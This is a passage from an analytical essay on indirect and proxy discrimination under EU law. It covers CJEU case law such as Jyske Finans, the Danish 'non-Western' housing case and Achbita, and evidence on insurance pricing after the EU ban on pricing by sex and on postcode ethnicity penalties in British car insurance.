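Less than two years later, the CJEU took a much narrower view in *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017). The claimant, Ismar Huskic, was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner, who was born in Denmark, applied for a loan to buy a used car. Their driving licences showed where they were born but not their nationality. The lender, Jyske Finans, asked Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit but asked his partner for nothing more. It required the extra document from every applicant whose licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association.

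Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but considered the discrimination direct. The CJEU disagreed with both. It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and traditions, so a country of birth cannot establish it alone. It also held that no one can presume that each state has only one ethnic group. Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats all live in Bosnia, for example, and the lender could not tell from the licence which group Huskic belonged to.

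That is a reasonable answer to the claim of direct discrimination, but the Court's answer on indirect discrimination is less convincing. Huskic's side argued that, whatever his ethnic origin, the practice favoured ethnic Danes. The Court replied that the lender treated everyone born outside the listed countries alike, and that indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin. On this reasoning, a rule is harder to challenge if it disadvantages more minorities.

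Huskic therefore lost without the lender having to justify its practice. Jyske Finans had said it was following anti-money-laundering rules, and the Danish court had asked whether those rules could justify the practice, but the CJEU saw no need to answer. If country of birth had been a protected ground, the dispute would have been about that justification. The directive does not list country of birth, and it expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality.

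A postal code is a weaker indicator of a person's ethnicity than country of birth, so after this judgment it is unlikely to count as inseparable from ethnic origin. A company could even have argued that a surcharge for a postal code with residents of Turkish, Moroccan and Somali origin did not particularly disadvantage any of these ethnic groups.

### "Non-Western" residents in Danish housing

The CJEU's *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (December 2025) concerns a much broader category, used in a Danish law on public housing. Under it, a housing area becomes a "transformation area", formerly a "hard ghetto area", if it meets two conditions for five years. It must do badly on at least two of four measures (employment, crime, education and income), and more than half of its residents must be "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries". Public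 family housing must then make up no more than 40% of the homes there by 2030, and tenants may lose their leases as a result. Areas that are just as deprived but have fewer non-Western residents face no such obligation.

For this purpose, an immigrant is someone born abroad who has no parent who is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. A descendant is someone born in Denmark who also has no such parent, or whose parents both kept a foreign citizenship. The Western countries are the EU members, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few smaller European states. All other countries, including Japan and Argentina, are non-Western. A Danish citizen born in Copenhagen can also count as non-Western.

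The CJEU repeated that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin. But the Danish category combines the person's country of birth with the parents' countries of birth and nationality, and sorts those countries into Western and non-Western. The Court held that such a combination can be based on ethnic origin, even if it covers many ethnic groups, because otherwise a government could avoid the directive by disadvantaging several groups rather than one.

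The legislature's documents can help show what the law is based on. One was a 2018 plan in which the government described how the ethnic composition of Denmark had changed and complained that refugees and their families had clustered in ghettos. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether the legislature acted on the ethnic origin of the majority in these areas. If it did, and the residents are worse off than those of comparable areas, the law is direct discrimination. In Ringparken, one of the two areas in the case, 55.6% of the residents counted as non-Western.

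Under the judgment, a measure can discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin without disadvantaging one particular ethnic group. The Court applied this to indirect discrimination as well, so someone in Huskic's position would probably have a better claim today. But the Court kept the rule against relying on a single criterion, citing Jyske Finans.

The legal scholars de Vries and Ganty consider this rule a serious loophole in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). They argue that people often discriminate because of a single feature, such as a surname or skin colour, that marks someone as belonging to an ethnic group in their society. A government could exploit the loophole by basing a measure on one criterion that the law does not protect.

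De Vries and Ganty also criticise the Court for discussing indirect discrimination at all in so clear a case. They ask which ethnic group the law would disadvantage if a judge decided that "non-Western" had nothing to do with ethnic origin. But they see a practical use for the discussion. Denmark could delete the reference to non-Western residents and use socio-economic criteria to target the same neighbourhoods. Tenants would then have to challenge a proxy, and the Court has already explained how a national court should examine the justification for it.

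Scoring models nearly always combine several criteria, so the rule that a single criterion cannot establish ethnic origin should help their users less than it helped Jyske Finans. Even so, the case for treating the electricity company's group as ethnic would be much weaker than the case for the Danish category. Birthplace, parents' birthplace and nationality describe where someone comes from, while a car and a year of birth do not. The Danish legislature had also recorded its thinking about ethnicity, and a company that only looked for bad debts would have no such documents.

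### Turning direct discrimination into indirect discrimination

An employer or company can try to avoid the strict ban by making its rule more general. The best-known example is about religion. Samira Achbita, a receptionist for the security company G4S in Belgium, told her employer in 2006 that she intended to wear a headscarf at work. G4S had an unwritten rule against visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. It then added the rule to its written regulations and dismissed her.

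In 2017 the CJEU held in *Achbita* that such a rule is not direct discrimination, because it covers all beliefs and requires everyone to dress neutrally. The rule could still be indirect discrimination, but the Court accepted an employer's wish to look neutral to customers as a legitimate aim. The employer had to apply the rule consistently and only to staff who deal with customers, and the Belgian court had to consider whether G4S could have offered Achbita a job out of customers' sight.

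On the same day, the Court decided the case of Asma Bougnaoui, an engineer whose French employer had dismissed her after a customer objected to her headscarf. It held that an employer cannot rely on the exception for genuine job requirements when it acts on a customer's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf. An employer is therefore much safer if it adopts a general ban before any customer complains.

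In *WABE* (2021), the Court again decided that a ban on all visible signs is not direct discrimination, since everyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on large, conspicuous signs can be direct discrimination, because some religions require their followers to cover their heads. Oddly, an employer who allows small crosses but not headscarves therefore faces the strict ban on direct discrimination, while one who forbids both can offer a justification. The Court did make that justification harder by requiring employers to show a genuine need for neutrality, not merely a preference.

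A company could use the same method to get around the British test of exact correspondence. If its model selected only dark-skinned customers, the company could add a few white ones and claim that the correspondence was no longer exact. It could not escape the argument from *CHEZ* so easily, because its reason for selecting the dark-skinned customers would not have changed, although someone would have to find evidence of that reason.

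There is nevertheless a good case for keeping direct discrimination narrow. The ban on it has so few exceptions that a criterion becomes almost unusable once courts classify it as direct discrimination. If a strong correlation with ethnicity were enough, a bank that asked about income before lending would discriminate directly in a country where most poor people belong to an ethnic minority. The bank could not defend itself by showing that people with low incomes default more often. Legislatures could solve this by allowing a general justification for direct discrimination, as they do for age, but then an openly racist employer could try to use that justification too.

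Another defence of *Achbita* is that G4S would also have told a colleague to take off a crucifix or a party badge. Critics answer that the rule places no burden on most employees, whereas Achbita had to choose between her job and what she saw as a religious duty. They are right about the unequal burden, but the ban on indirect discrimination exists to deal with neutral rules that weigh more heavily on some people. The Court's reasoning is weaker where it readily accepts a company's image as a reason for the rule.

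### Testing an algorithm for inseparable proxies

Weerts and colleagues turned the case law on inseparable criteria into a framework for algorithms. A claimant would have to show proxy capacity, meaning that the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inseparable from a protected ground. She would also have to show proxy use, meaning that this criterion had a significant influence on the worse result she received. For example, photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but this does not prove that a model analysing them uses it.

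A combination of inputs can have this capacity even if no single input does. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. It now has many female graduates, so attendance alone is a poor predictor of sex. But everyone above a certain age who attended it is a man, so an employer who required both attendance and that minimum age would discriminate directly against women. To look for such combinations, an auditor can train a second model, of the same kind as the one in use, to predict the protected characteristic from the inputs.

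To test proxy use, the auditor changes only the suspected proxy and checks whether the score changes. This is simple when the proxy is one box on a form, but much harder when it is a photograph or a style of writing, because it is unclear what the auditor should change. The auditor also needs access to the model.

Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that a statistical link between the proxy and the protected characteristic is enough for indirect discrimination, but that direct discrimination by proxy requires a deterministic link. Courts often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. Dekker, for example, would not have been pregnant but for being a woman. No court has explicitly said that the link must be deterministic, and the framework covers only the clearest cases, so a model that passes both tests may still discriminate.

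The first part of the framework was tested on data about 48,842 people from the American census of 1994. Of the people recorded as husbands, 19,715 were men and one was a woman. A court would almost certainly accept the link between being a husband and being a man despite the one exception, because it follows from the meaning of the word. All 23 people born in Laos were in the racial category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. A court would be less likely to accept that link, because the sample is very small and, as *Jyske Finans* shows, a country of birth does not determine ethnic origin.

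### Is a 90% proxy enough?

The electricity company's group would probably fail this test. Its members are 90% dark-skinned and 10% white, which rules out an exact correspondence. It is also hard to say that any particular member would have driven a different car, or lived elsewhere, but for his ethnic origin.

A higher percentage would not necessarily help, because even 100% can be luck in a small group. In the illustrative area, 13.5% of the 10,000 customers are dark-skinned. Randomly dividing all the customers into groups of three would produce about eight groups with only dark-skinned members. A model that sorts people into thousands of small groups will create some perfect proxies by chance.

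On the other hand, 90% is not clearly too low for the CJEU, which is less strict than the British courts. In *WABE*, the Court thought that a ban on large signs could be direct discrimination, even though it also affected people who wear them for political rather than religious reasons. The Court seemed to rely on the fact that certain religions require such signs. A claimant with a 90% proxy would need a similar explanation of why the criterion is linked to the ethnic group.

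| Criterion | Share of the people selected who belong to the group | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Practically 100% women | Yes |
| Being a husband, in the census data | Over 99.9% men | Almost certainly |
| Birth in Laos, in the census data | 100% Asian or Pacific Islander, but only 23 people | Probably not |
| The car, postal code and birth years | 90% dark-skinned | Probably not, unless the company chose them because of ethnic origin |
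| Living in Ringparken | 55.6% "non-Western" | Yes, if the legislature acted on ethnic origin and the residents are worse off |

The bottom two rows show how much the company's reason can matter. If the deposit was a case of masking, meaning the company chose its criteria because of ethnic origin, it is direct discrimination under *CHEZ* whether the match is 90% or 60%. If the company reached the same group by looking for unpaid debts, it faces only a claim of indirect discrimination. A 90% match is strong evidence for that claim if the group is large enough for the deposit to affect many dark-skinned customers. A claimant may have no right to see the records that would show which happened.

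## What replaced sex in European insurance pricing

On 21 December 2012, insurers across the EU had to stop charging men and women different prices for the same new policy. Until then, many had openly used sex to set prices because it helps predict claims. The ban is therefore an unusually good test of what companies do when they can no longer use a protected ground. If they turn to proxies, prices should depend more on things that differ between men and women, such as engine size and occupation.

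### The Test-Achats judgment

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states make an exception where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the exception was valid.

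The CJEU's *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) struck the exception down. The Council of the EU had argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations, because insurers sort people by statistical risk, which can differ between the sexes. The Court did not dispute the statistics, but answered that the directive's purpose was equal premiums, so the directive already treated men and women as comparable, and an exception with no time limit worked against that purpose. This rather formal argument does not address whether sex-based prices are unfair when the data behind them are right.

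Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine size is acceptable in car insurance even if men drive more powerful cars, but the driver's height or weight is not. Insurers may also keep collecting data on customers' sex, for example to calculate reserves, and may aim advertising at one sex. The guidelines set no limit on how much extra an insurer may charge for a permitted factor.

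### How engine size takes over part of the effect of sex

*Gender and insurance* (2011), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera for the Association of British Insurers, examines the likely effects of a ban. In one example, 70 of 100 women drive a 1-litre car and 30 drive a 3-litre car, while 30 of 100 men drive a 1-litre car and 70 drive a 3-litre car. The table shows Oxera's prices before and after the ban, along with a corrected version discussed below.

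| | Before the ban | Sex removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 1-litre car | £1,000 | £1,150 | £1,283 |
| Man, 1-litre car | £1,500 | £1,150 | £1,283 |
| Woman, 3-litre car | £2,000 | £2,700 | £2,567 |
| Man, 3-litre car | £3,000 | £2,700 | £2,567 |
| Average for women | £1,300 | £1,615 | £1,668 |
| Average for men | £2,550 | £2,235 | £2,182 |

Suppose the prices before the ban match what each kind of driver costs the insurer. After the ban, the insurer needs one price for 3-litre cars that covers the cost of insuring them. Since 70% of their drivers are men, that price is 0.3 × £2,000 + 0.7 × £3,000 = £2,700. The same calculation for 1-litre cars gives £1,150.

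Before the ban, a bigger engine doubled the price for both women and men. Now it multiplies the price by 2.35. The whole increase arises because a driver with a big engine is probably a man, so the charge for the engine now includes part of the effect of sex. As with the electricity deposit, this can happen without anyone intending it.

The ban reduces the average difference between men's and women's premiums from £1,250 to £620. But a woman with a 3-litre car pays 35% more than before, because most drivers of 3-litre cars are men. If 99% of 3-litre drivers were men and 99% of 1-litre drivers were women, almost everybody would pay about the same as before the ban.

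Oxera also imagines red and blue cars that are equally risky. Men drive 80% of the red cars and women drive 80% of the blue ones. An insurer that priced by colour after the ban would charge £1,400 for a red car and £1,100 for a blue one. Colour is a pure proxy here, so if a regulator banned its use, prices would lose only the information that colour gives about sex. Engine size is harder to deal with because it is both a real risk factor and a proxy.

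### What happened to British premiums

The ban mattered most to young drivers. Shortly before it, British men aged 17 to 20 paid an average of £2,976 for car insurance, while women of that age paid £1,694 (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2011).

*One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013), by the British price comparison site Uswitch, reported that the overall gap between men's and women's premiums had narrowed from 14% to 2%. Actuarial Post's *Young female drivers hardest hit by EU gender directive* reported that, over twelve months, quotes rose by 20.7% for women aged 17 to 20 and fell by 21.6% for men of that age.

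These figures suggest that insurers did not immediately find a good substitute for sex, since the gap would otherwise have shrunk less. But one month is not long for rebuilding a pricing model, and the average also depends on who asks for a quote. Other changes at about the same time also make the figures harder to interpret. *More for less* (Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen, 2016) mentions a British reform of April 2013 that made personal injury claims cheaper to litigate and aimed to reduce fraud.

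When the ban began, the director of AA Insurance, a large British broker, said it had led insurers to reassess age, occupation and postcode, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance*. The AA's price index then suggested that insurers were giving more weight to factors such as occupation.

In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch defended insurers' use of occupation. It said that insurers can learn something about a person's driving habits and lifestyle from their occupation, and that they had used it long before the ban. It also cited a 2011 survey, but this is weak evidence because insurers could still ask for a driver's sex at the time and had no need for a proxy.

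A better test would compare quotes for an imaginary driver before and after the ban, changing only the driver's occupation. If occupation had started to stand in for sex, the extra charge for mostly male occupations should have grown, especially for young drivers, whose premiums had differed most by sex. A reform that cut all premiums by the same percentage would not affect this comparison, but new claims data could, as could a reform that reduced claims more in some occupations than in others. According to the Commission's guidelines, Belgium and the Netherlands had already barred the use of sex in pricing car insurance, so a researcher could check whether the weight given to occupation changed there too.

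Men in Britain still get higher quotes on average. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone attributes this to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions, rather than to the customer's title or sex. That may well be right, but we would expect the same pattern in Oxera's example, where the insurer no longer uses sex and engine size acts as a partial proxy for it.

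### Audits in Italy and Ireland

Researchers have also tested whether insurers obey the ban by requesting quotes for imaginary drivers who are identical except for one characteristic. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues did this on a popular Italian comparison site for *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). They collected quotes from nine companies in 2020 for about 2,000 driver profiles, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

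Fabris and colleagues found that both sex and birthplace directly affected prices. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. They found the same kind of effect when they checked some of the quotes on one company's own website, so the comparison site was not the only cause.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries (*Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025). They also sent some identical queries twice to measure how much prices varied for the same inputs.

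| Change to the driver | Median change in the cheapest quote | Median change in the average of the five cheapest | Cheapest quotes within €5 of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same query twice) | €0 | €0 | 98% |
| Woman instead of man | €0 | €0 | 89% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€29 | +€113 | 10% |
| Born in China instead of Milan | +€103 | +€128 | 10% |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | +€125 | +€252 | 0% |

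Women were not systematically quoted higher or lower prices than men. Even so, the cheapest quote differed by more than €5 in 11% of the pairs, compared with 2% of the identical queries. Some prices therefore still seem to depend on the driver's sex, in either direction, which the ban does not allow.

Birthplace has a much larger effect, but it is not on the closed list of protected grounds. *Jyske Finans* makes it hard to treat a country of birth as ethnic origin, although a driver born in Morocco could at least try to claim indirect discrimination. An Italian born in Naples pays more than one born in Milan, even if both now live on the same street, and would probably have no claim under the directives. A semi-closed list would give a court a basis for considering such a claim.

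In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, one driver says that insurers' systems now link customers' personal information to their Italian tax code, so someone buying insurance can't easily compare the price with what another person would pay.

For *Pricing risk*, Byrne collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers in Ireland, varying the driver's name, age, occupation and address, among other things. Byrne found no difference between the quotes for men and women. Place of residence and occupation, particularly retail work, strongly affected the quotes. Byrne concludes that the ban on pricing by sex is working well there.

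That conclusion is too broad, because an audit that changes only the driver's sex can find an insurer that still uses sex but can't find a proxy. In Oxera's example, a man and a woman with the same 3-litre car both pay £2,700 after the ban, so the insurer would pass Byrne's test. To find out whether the Irish surcharge for retail work partly reflects the sex of retail workers, a researcher would need to know how many claims men and women in retail make, which quotes alone don't show.

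### How actuaries measure and correct the shift

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, describe the problem with a short formula. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a driver with engine size x and sex d. If an insurer leaves out sex and predicts the cost from engine size alone, the price is

$$\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

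where P(d | x) is the share of each sex among drivers with that engine. This share is 70% men for 3-litre cars and 30% men for 1-litre cars, so the formula contains a guess about the driver's sex. Actuaries call this proxy discrimination. The correction is to use the same shares for every engine size:

$$h^*(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d)$$

The insurer can choose the fixed shares P*(d) in different ways. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the shares among all customers as the most natural choice. In Oxera's example, half of all customers are men and half are women, so the prices become £1,250 and £2,500. The insurer then collects £375,000 from its 200 customers, but their claims cost £385,000. Using 57% men and 43% women for both engine sizes covers the claims and gives the corrected prices in the table. Insurance for the bigger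 engine again costs exactly twice as much as for the smaller one.

A single insurer would struggle to charge these prices. Drivers of 1-litre cars would pay £1,283 but cost £1,150 on average, so a competitor could charge them £1,200 and still profit. The insurer would be left with drivers of 3-litre cars, who pay £2,567 but cost £2,700. Oxera therefore considered the prices unsustainable unless insurers with low-cost customers compensated those with high-cost ones, or the law banned every factor that correlates with sex. A rule requiring all insurers to make the correction would also remove the competitor's advantage.

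Men pay £620 more than women on average without the correction and £513 more with it. The £513 gap remains because more men drive cars with big engines, so only about £107 of the original gap came from using engine size as a proxy for sex. A claim of indirect discrimination would start from the whole £620, and the split would matter when the insurer tried to justify its prices.

Lindholm and colleagues also propose a score from 0 to 1 for a whole set of prices. They define a set as free of proxy discrimination if every price is a flat amount plus a fixed mix of the men's and women's prices, with weights that add up to at most 1. They then find the set of this kind closest to the actual prices. The score is the share of the variation in the actual prices that is missing from that closest set.

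Pricing by car colour scores 1, the maximum, because colour makes no difference to the cost of insuring either men or women. Pricing by engine size in Oxera's example scores only about 0.001, because subtracting a flat £325 from the men's old prices gives £1,175 and £2,675, each within £25 of what the insurer now charges. The score is therefore a very lenient test of a factor with a large effect of its own, even if that factor has also absorbed some of the effect of sex.

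A low score can also hide proxy discrimination against a small group. *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*, from City St George's, University of London, describes how researchers applied their methods to real car insurance data, with ethnicity as the protected ground. They found that young drivers from one ethnic group systematically got higher prices, partly because of proxies. To find such cases, they also compare each customer's price with the closest price free of proxy discrimination.

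Like Sharma's adjustment of education data, all of these methods need data on the protected ground, because an insurer can't calculate μ(x, d) unless it knows which past customers were men and which were women. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) calls this requirement counterintuitive. It causes little legal difficulty for sex, because the Commission's guidelines let insurers keep the data and use them in aggregate as long as individual men and women pay the same. Applying these methods to ethnicity is much harder, because many companies have no data on it.

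### Telling a risk factor from a proxy

Insurers can offer the reasonable and testable defence that drivers of powerful cars, or people in certain jobs, make more claims whether they are men or women. The Geneva Association (2014), an insurance think tank, expected insurers to rely more on factors like engine size after the ban, and thought the new prices might reflect risk more precisely than sex alone had.

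Comparing claims separately for men and women shows how much of a price difference reflects sex. In Oxera's example, 3-litre cars cost 2.35 times as much as 1-litre cars overall, but twice as much among women and twice as much among men. The twofold difference reflects the engine, and the increase from 2 to 2.35 reflects sex. In the example of the red and blue cars, the difference disappears within each sex. To test occupation, an insurer would compare women in mostly male jobs with women in mostly female jobs, then do the same for men. Some jobs may have few women, so the insurer would need a lot of data to get a reliable answer.

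Better information about driving can also reduce the problem. If men make more claims only because they drive more miles, an insurer that knows everyone's mileage does not need to know their sex. Men would still pay more on average, but because of their mileage. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states more generally that the corrected and uncorrected prices are the same if sex does not help predict claims once the other factors are known. But measuring how people drive may require a tracking device in the car, and many customers would rather tell an insurer their sex than be tracked.

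The Commission's guidelines allow an insurer to use engine size because it is a true risk factor, but they don't settle how large the surcharge may be. A court could hold that the surcharge is necessary only as far as it reflects the engine's own effect on risk, so that a ratio of 2 is justified but 2.35 is not. To make that argument, a claimant would need claims data by sex and engine size, which the insurer has. Adding more grounds to the protected list would not help her, because sex is already on it.

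## Postcodes and ethnicity in British car insurance

British insurers set car insurance prices partly by postcode. In 2022 Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, reported that insurers charged much more in areas where most residents were people of colour. It called the difference an "ethnicity penalty". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published its own analysis of six million policies in December 2025. Its staff had the insurers' forecasts of what each policy would cost them in claims, which researchers who collect quotes do not have.

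Rakow and Mitchell (2022), in *Postcode Lottery?*, trace the suspicion, which predates both studies, to 2016 research by the company Webber Phillips. That research, *Ethnic penalties*, compared all 125 postcode areas in the UK and found that differences in ethnic composition could account for about 60% of the variation in average premiums. This correlation doesn't show why premiums differ, because cities have more traffic and theft as well as more ethnic diversity.

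### Quotes and debt clients

Citizens Advice hired the consultancy Europe Economics, which requested 649 quotes in the summer of 2021 for six imaginary customers in eight English postcodes. It used two common car models and kept most other details the same, including the customer's job and clean claims record. In postcodes where more than half the population were people of colour, insurers quoted at least £280 a year more than in the postcode with the fewest people of colour. The difference was larger where the share of people of colour was higher.

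Crime did not seem to explain the difference in quotes. The average quote in one low-crime area where most residents were people of colour was more than double the average in a largely white area with much more crime. Citizens Advice also checked deprivation, road accidents and population density, and concluded that none of these common risk factors explained the difference. But eight postcodes are too few to separate the effect of ethnicity from those of four other characteristics, since one unusual postcode could change the result. The charity also had no figures for what drivers in these postcodes claimed.

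Its second source was the household budgets of people who asked it for help with debt. Among about 18,000 clients in 2021, people of colour reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, and differences in age, gender and income did not explain the gap. In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 15,000 clients from 2022. After similar adjustments, people of colour paid an estimated £864 and white people £616. The gap was largest for Black clients, at £297. But their model explained only about a fifth of the variation in what clients paid.

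Citizens Advice's *Popping the Bonnet* updated the estimate in 2024, using data on 20,495 clients and adjusting for disability as well. The gap came to £307. The charity still had no data on claims, and it did not adjust for where people lived.

The £280 from the quotes does not by itself explain the £250 from the budgets, although Citizens Advice drew attention to how similar the figures are. The charity estimates that 26% of people of colour in England live in the affected areas, compared with 2% of white people. If insurers charged £280 extra only in those areas, people of colour would pay about £67 more on average than white people. The rest of the £250 would have to come from something else, such as smaller surcharges in less diverse areas, differences in people's cars and claims records, or ways in which people who seek debt advice differ from other drivers.

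### Why the customer's name made no difference

Citizens Advice found no statistically significant difference in price between the imaginary customers with different names, according to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*. This is some evidence that insurers weren't using names to guess ethnicity, but it isn't strong, because 649 quotes spread over six customers and eight postcodes come to about 14 for each combination, and a small effect could go unnoticed.

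Even a perfect name test would not detect the effect of postcodes on what each ethnic group pays, because it compares people who live in the same place. Suppose that 1,000 drivers live in each of two postcodes. In the first, 800 are people of colour and everybody pays £900. In the second, 100 are people of colour and everybody pays £600. Changing a driver's name never changes the quote, yet people of colour pay £867 on average and white drivers pay £655. Audits that change only the driver's sex also miss price differences that arise through other factors.

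In this example, 200 white drivers also pay £900. In the areas actually affected, Citizens Advice counted about 1.9 million people of colour and 845,000 white people, so roughly three in ten residents are white. Like Anelia Nikolova in Dupnitsa, these white residents may be able to claim even though they don't belong to the disadvantaged group.

### The regulator's six million policies

The FCA's study, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, used records of policies from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the market. The researchers started with 12.6 million records and kept 6.1 million after removing cancelled policies, policies for more than one car, records without a usable forecast of claims, and some others.

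The records did not include ethnicity, so the researchers matched each customer's postcode to the 2021 census, which gives the ethnic make-up of areas with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They combined all minority groups into one because many areas had too few members of some groups for reliable estimates.

The regulator and the charity agree that, before any adjustment, premiums were much higher in areas with more minority residents. The unadjusted gap for Luton, a town north of London, was almost £300. The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The most important factor they held constant was the expected claims cost, the insurer's own forecast of what it will pay out on a policy. They also adjusted for age, whether the area was urban, the insurer and type of policy, how long the customer had held it and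 whether it renewed automatically. The model accounted for about 83% of the variation in premiums, measured on a logarithmic scale.

After these adjustments, Luton's gap shrank to £28 on an average premium of £627. The table includes two other places from the regulator's list of seven for comparison. Its last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| | Minority residents | Average premium | Adjusted premium in an all-white area | Unexplained difference | Difference recalculated from the regression |
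|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £352 | £4 | £4 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £743 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 | £46 |

The published differences don't quite match the regression behind them. *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, a companion document by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, gives the full results. These imply that, other things being equal, a premium rises by nearly a fifth as an area goes from no minority residents to only minority residents. For Luton, with 43%, the premium would be about 8% higher than in an all-white area, a difference of £46. The published figure is £28, and it is unclear why. In all seven places the published difference is about 64p for each percentage point of minority residents, however high the local premium, as if the researchers had applied the increase to one typical premium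 rather than to each place's own. Even £46 is far less than £300, so the main finding still holds, but the regulator's most quoted number, £28, may be too low.

The £28 is also an average for everyone in Luton. If insurers add it by postcode, white and minority customers both pay the extra £28. If it comes from something that differs between neighbours, such as how long they have held a licence, it could be about £65 for each minority customer and nothing for white ones. Data on areas can't distinguish between these possibilities.

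### Which differences to adjust for

Citizens Advice could not take claims into account, which seriously weakens its figures as evidence of unfair pricing. Much of the price gap it estimated may reflect differences in risk. If drivers in Luton have more accidents or more cars stolen, insurers have to recover the cost of those claims through premiums.

The regulator's approach has the opposite weakness. It adjusted for the costs that insurers forecast, and errors in those forecasts can correlate with ethnicity. Suppose that drivers in two areas cost an insurer £400 each, but its model wrongly predicts £500 per driver in the area with more minority residents. The insurer adds 20% to its forecasts, so it charges £480 in one area and £600 in the other. A regression that adjusts for the forecasts would show no unexplained difference, although the insurer's error caused the entire £120 gap.

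The best evidence in the insurers' favour comes from Barakov and colleagues, who compared the forecasts with the claims that insurers had paid. If insurers were overestimating risk in minority areas, forecasts should exceed claims by more in those areas. Forecasts exceeded claims everywhere, but by a roughly constant amount across nine-tenths of areas. As a percentage of the forecast, the excess was smaller where more minority residents lived.

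There are reasons to treat this finding with caution. The excess was larger in the last tenth of areas, where about half or more of residents belong to ethnic minorities, but the researchers attributed this mainly to outliers. Citizens Advice had found its surcharge in areas of this kind. The claims data were also poor. Insurers' forecasts averaged £329 per policy, but recorded claims payments averaged only £223, perhaps partly because some claims were still unsettled.

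The researchers tried to run the regression with actual claims instead of forecasts but couldn't, because in 53% of cases the figure for claims was either zero or missing, and they often couldn't tell which. Most drivers don't claim in a given year, so actuaries have methods for data with many zeros, but missing figures are a bigger problem. If one insurer left the field blank when it had paid nothing and another left it blank when it had lost the record, no method could recover the true cost.

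When the researchers left out customers who made no claim, claims rose faster than forecasts as the share of minority residents increased. They took this to suggest that claims in such areas are more expensive. That may be true, but it is little help in judging whether the forecasts are fair, because a forecast also reflects the chance that the customer will not claim.

Even if insurers could forecast risk perfectly, people would still disagree about which causes of risk they may charge for. *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs*, a YourMoney.com article, quotes the argument that racism in education, employment and housing shows up in many of the factors insurers use. Each factor may be legitimate, but together they can leave people of colour worse off. For example, someone who can't afford a house with a garage parks on the street, where the car is more likely to be stolen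 or hit. An insurer that charges more for street parking is pricing a real risk, but it is also passing on the effects of an unequal housing market.

Barakov and colleagues found that expected claims rose strongly with crime and the share of people on low incomes. They left these factors out of the main regression because the data were sparse and added little. Including them would probably have shrunk the unexplained price gap further, but it would not have shown that the remaining gap was fair. Adjusting for poverty measures how much of the gap is associated with poverty, but people can still disagree about whether poor drivers should pay more.

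### What the regulator could not explain

The FCA did not have the insurers' full pricing algorithms or a complete list of the factors they used. Its researchers suggest the remaining difference could reflect running costs, risk factors missing from the forecasts, or an extra charge for uncertainty where insurers have few customers. Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, adds in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the forecasts may not include motoring convictions. Reynolds writes that the regulator does not know the cause and probably can't know it.

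That seems too pessimistic. An outsider with one large dataset may never find the cause, but an insurer has its own model and can work out how a price was built. It could split the price for each customer in Luton and Ipswich into the forecast, the overheads and any charge for uncertainty. The regulator could ask a few insurers to do this.

Some of the possible causes are also easier to defend than others. If claims in minority areas are higher than the forecasts predict, the extra charge reflects a real cost. An extra charge for uncertainty is harder to justify, since customers would pay more only because their insurer knows less about neighbourhoods like theirs. Charging more for convictions is somewhere in between. Convictions probably predict claims, but if the police stop drivers of colour more often, those drivers will get more convictions for the same driving.

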